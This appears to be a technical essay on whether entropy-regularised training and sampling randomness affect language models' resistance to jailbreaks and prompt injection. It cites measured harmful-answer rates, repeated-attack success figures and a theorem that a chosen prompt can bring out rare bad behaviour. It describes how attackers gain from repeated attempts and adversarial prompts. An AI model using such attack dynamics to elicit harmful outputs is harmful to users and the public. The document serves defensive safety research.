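The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/α) and rescales. Every response the starting model could give therefore keeps some probability, and Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 version of the reward theorem assumes this. Safety may instead require that certain outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, never occur.

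Suppose the starting model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and the reward for all such responses is lower by the same amount. A reduction of 4.6α brings their probability down to 1 in 10,000, and 16.1α brings it down to 1 in a billion. No finite reduction brings it to zero. Doubling the temperature α while keeping the first reduction fixed raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

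This conflict concerns the optimal policy more than the guarantee. The KL version of the theorem also covers policies that never give certain responses. Deleting responses with total probability h from the optimal policy lowers its guaranteed return by exactly α log(1/(1 − h)). This is about 0.0001α when h is 1 in 10,000, so the theorem gives a designer almost no reason to keep those responses.

In practice, nobody can list every harmful response, and a standard network gives every token some probability. Some sampling rules discard unlikely tokens, but they do so regardless of whether the tokens are harmful.

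### Rare outputs in many samples

If a response has probability p, it appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 63%.

| Probability of a harmful response | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

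Testing can easily miss such responses because, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, people use a released model far more often and on more varied inputs than its testers did. If testers find no harmful response in 10,000 samples, they can be 95% confident only that the probability of one is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 300 harmful responses in a million.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. They first took one answer to each, choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at a sampling temperature of 1.

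| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and another model judged the answers. With this many answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63% of requests as producing harm even if the model never did. The comparison also changes the number of answers and the sampling temperature together, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

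Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities with fewer samples by using an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They correct for the alteration with importance weights, as in the 2022 proof. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the highest probabilities found in a small test to the much larger number of queries after release.

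### What sampling temperature does to refusals

Sampling temperature rescales a trained model's token probabilities, so it is not the α in the theorems, which weights entropy during training. Studies of sampling temperature therefore show how randomness affects a model's answers, but don't test the effect of training with an entropy bonus.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer among its 49 rose with temperature.

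Both can happen because temperature changes how the risk is spread over requests. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, trying each one 49 times succeeds on only 20. If each request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but 49 tries succeed on virtually all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift toward the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

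In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision varied between refusal, partial help and compliance on 5–12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from hardware rounding and from the judge. Full compliance was still lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, but Larsen suggests this may be because the answers were less coherent, not safer.

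The effect of sampling temperature on the success of hostile prompts depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. For another attack, temperature mainly changed how much the model's assigned persona mattered. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that most papers neither fix nor report the temperature, so their success rates are hard to compare.

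### Repeated prompt injections

Developers now publish success rates for repeated prompt injections. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for several models. The last column below gives the success rate that would result if every attempt had the same, independent chance of succeeding.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if all attempts were alike |
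|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but the measured rates are lower than the simple formula predicts, as one would expect if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 email attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on the same model. None of these comparisons varies the model's entropy.

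### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt unchanged, but some attackers can choose the prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that such an attacker may turn a rare behaviour into a common one.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight w, and a well-behaved one. A score from −1 to 1 rates each sentence, and the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ. Suppose that each sentence drawn from the bad component provides, on average, more than b nats of evidence that it came from there. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt of

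$$\frac1b\Big(\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\Big)$$

sentences brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

The proof applies Bayes' rule. Text typical of the bad component shifts weight towards it, and the odds grow exponentially with the length of the text. With b = 2 and ε = 0.1, a starting weight of 1 in 10,000 requires 7 sentences and a starting weight of 1 in 100 million requires only 12, so making the behaviour rarer gives limited protection.

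The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also assumes that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. A model whose output did not depend on its prompt, and which produced a bad sentence 1% of the time, would violate the first assumption. No prompt could raise that rate, so full support alone does not make a model vulnerable in this way. A model that can return to good behaviour partway through a text may also violate the first assumption.

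Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the hidden component, so they used a copy of the model trained to behave badly in its place. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. They acknowledge that their results concern only the next sentence, and that limiting prompt length could be a safeguard.

The theorem does not settle whether entropy helps, because a higher training temperature could raise w, which shortens the prompt an attacker needs, but could also make the components harder to tell apart, which lengthens it. Wolf and colleagues estimated that b was one-fifth as large before the model's safety training, and conjectured that such training lowers w while raising b.

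### Where randomness helps the defender

Some attacks need the model to respond predictably. If an attack depends on ten responses in a row, each going as planned 90% of the time, it succeeds in only 35% of attempts. This unpredictability protects a system that blocks the attacker after one failure, but an attacker who gets ten independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Randomness also makes attacks harder to design. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, an automated search for hostile text did not converge reliably within 1,000 steps when the defence was highly random. According to the paper, the measured robustness may therefore be an overestimate. Gradient attacks can fail against noisy image classifiers for the same reason.

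*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the answers. Even without combining the answers, the changes cut attack success by at least half at nearly every noise level, because machine-generated hostile text tends to stop working when its characters change. Like policy smoothing, SmoothLLM adds randomness to the input, so it needs no entropy bonus.

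Entropy could help more directly when a system samples several answers and keeps the safest. If a hostile prompt produces a harmful answer 90% of the time, there is a 19% chance that all 16 independent samples are harmful, so a perfect selector would find a safe answer in the other 81% of cases. If the model always gave the same harmful answer, the selector would have no safe answer to pick. *Saffron-1* (2025) combines sampling with a safety reward model, and in one test it cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 41%.

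Choosing the best of several answers works only as well as the selector, which may misjudge them. An attacker can also respond with a longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that choosing the best of n answers adds only (log n)/b sentences to the prompt length in their theorem. With b = 2, choosing from 100 answers adds about 2.3 sentences.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

Searches of research papers up to early December 2026 found no proof that training a large language model to higher entropy makes it resist hostile prompts, and no controlled experiment testing this. Recent work on entropy bonuses, such as *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), studies learning and accuracy instead.

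The nearest safety result, *Token Buncher* (2025), defends a model by lowering its entropy on harmful requests rather than raising it. Someone who later retrains the model to be harmful then has less variety to reinforce. Lowering entropy directly gave only limited protection, and the paper adds further measures. The attacker in this paper changes the model's weights rather than its prompt.

A controlled experiment would train copies of one starting model with the same data, rewards and computing budget, varying only the entropy. It would have to control the entropy each copy reaches, not just the weight on the entropy bonus. In *Magistral* (2025), the same weight let entropy fall on mathematics problems but made it rise sharply on a mix of mathematics and code. The copies should also match in ordinary ability, refusals of plainly worded harmful requests and KL divergence from the starting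 model, since any of these could explain a difference in robustness.

Each copy would then answer at several sampling temperatures, including zero. The results at zero would show whether an advantage came from training, and so persisted, or from random sampling, and so disappeared. The attacker would need the same number of attempts against each copy and would need to be able to adapt to it by averaging over its random answers.

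The judge would need to be checked separately on each copy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each would give measured rates of 46% and 60%.

The experiment would need many samples if the harms were rare. Distinguishing a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 235,000 independent answers per copy. Angell and colleagues' weighting method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples in their tests, so it could make the experiment practical.
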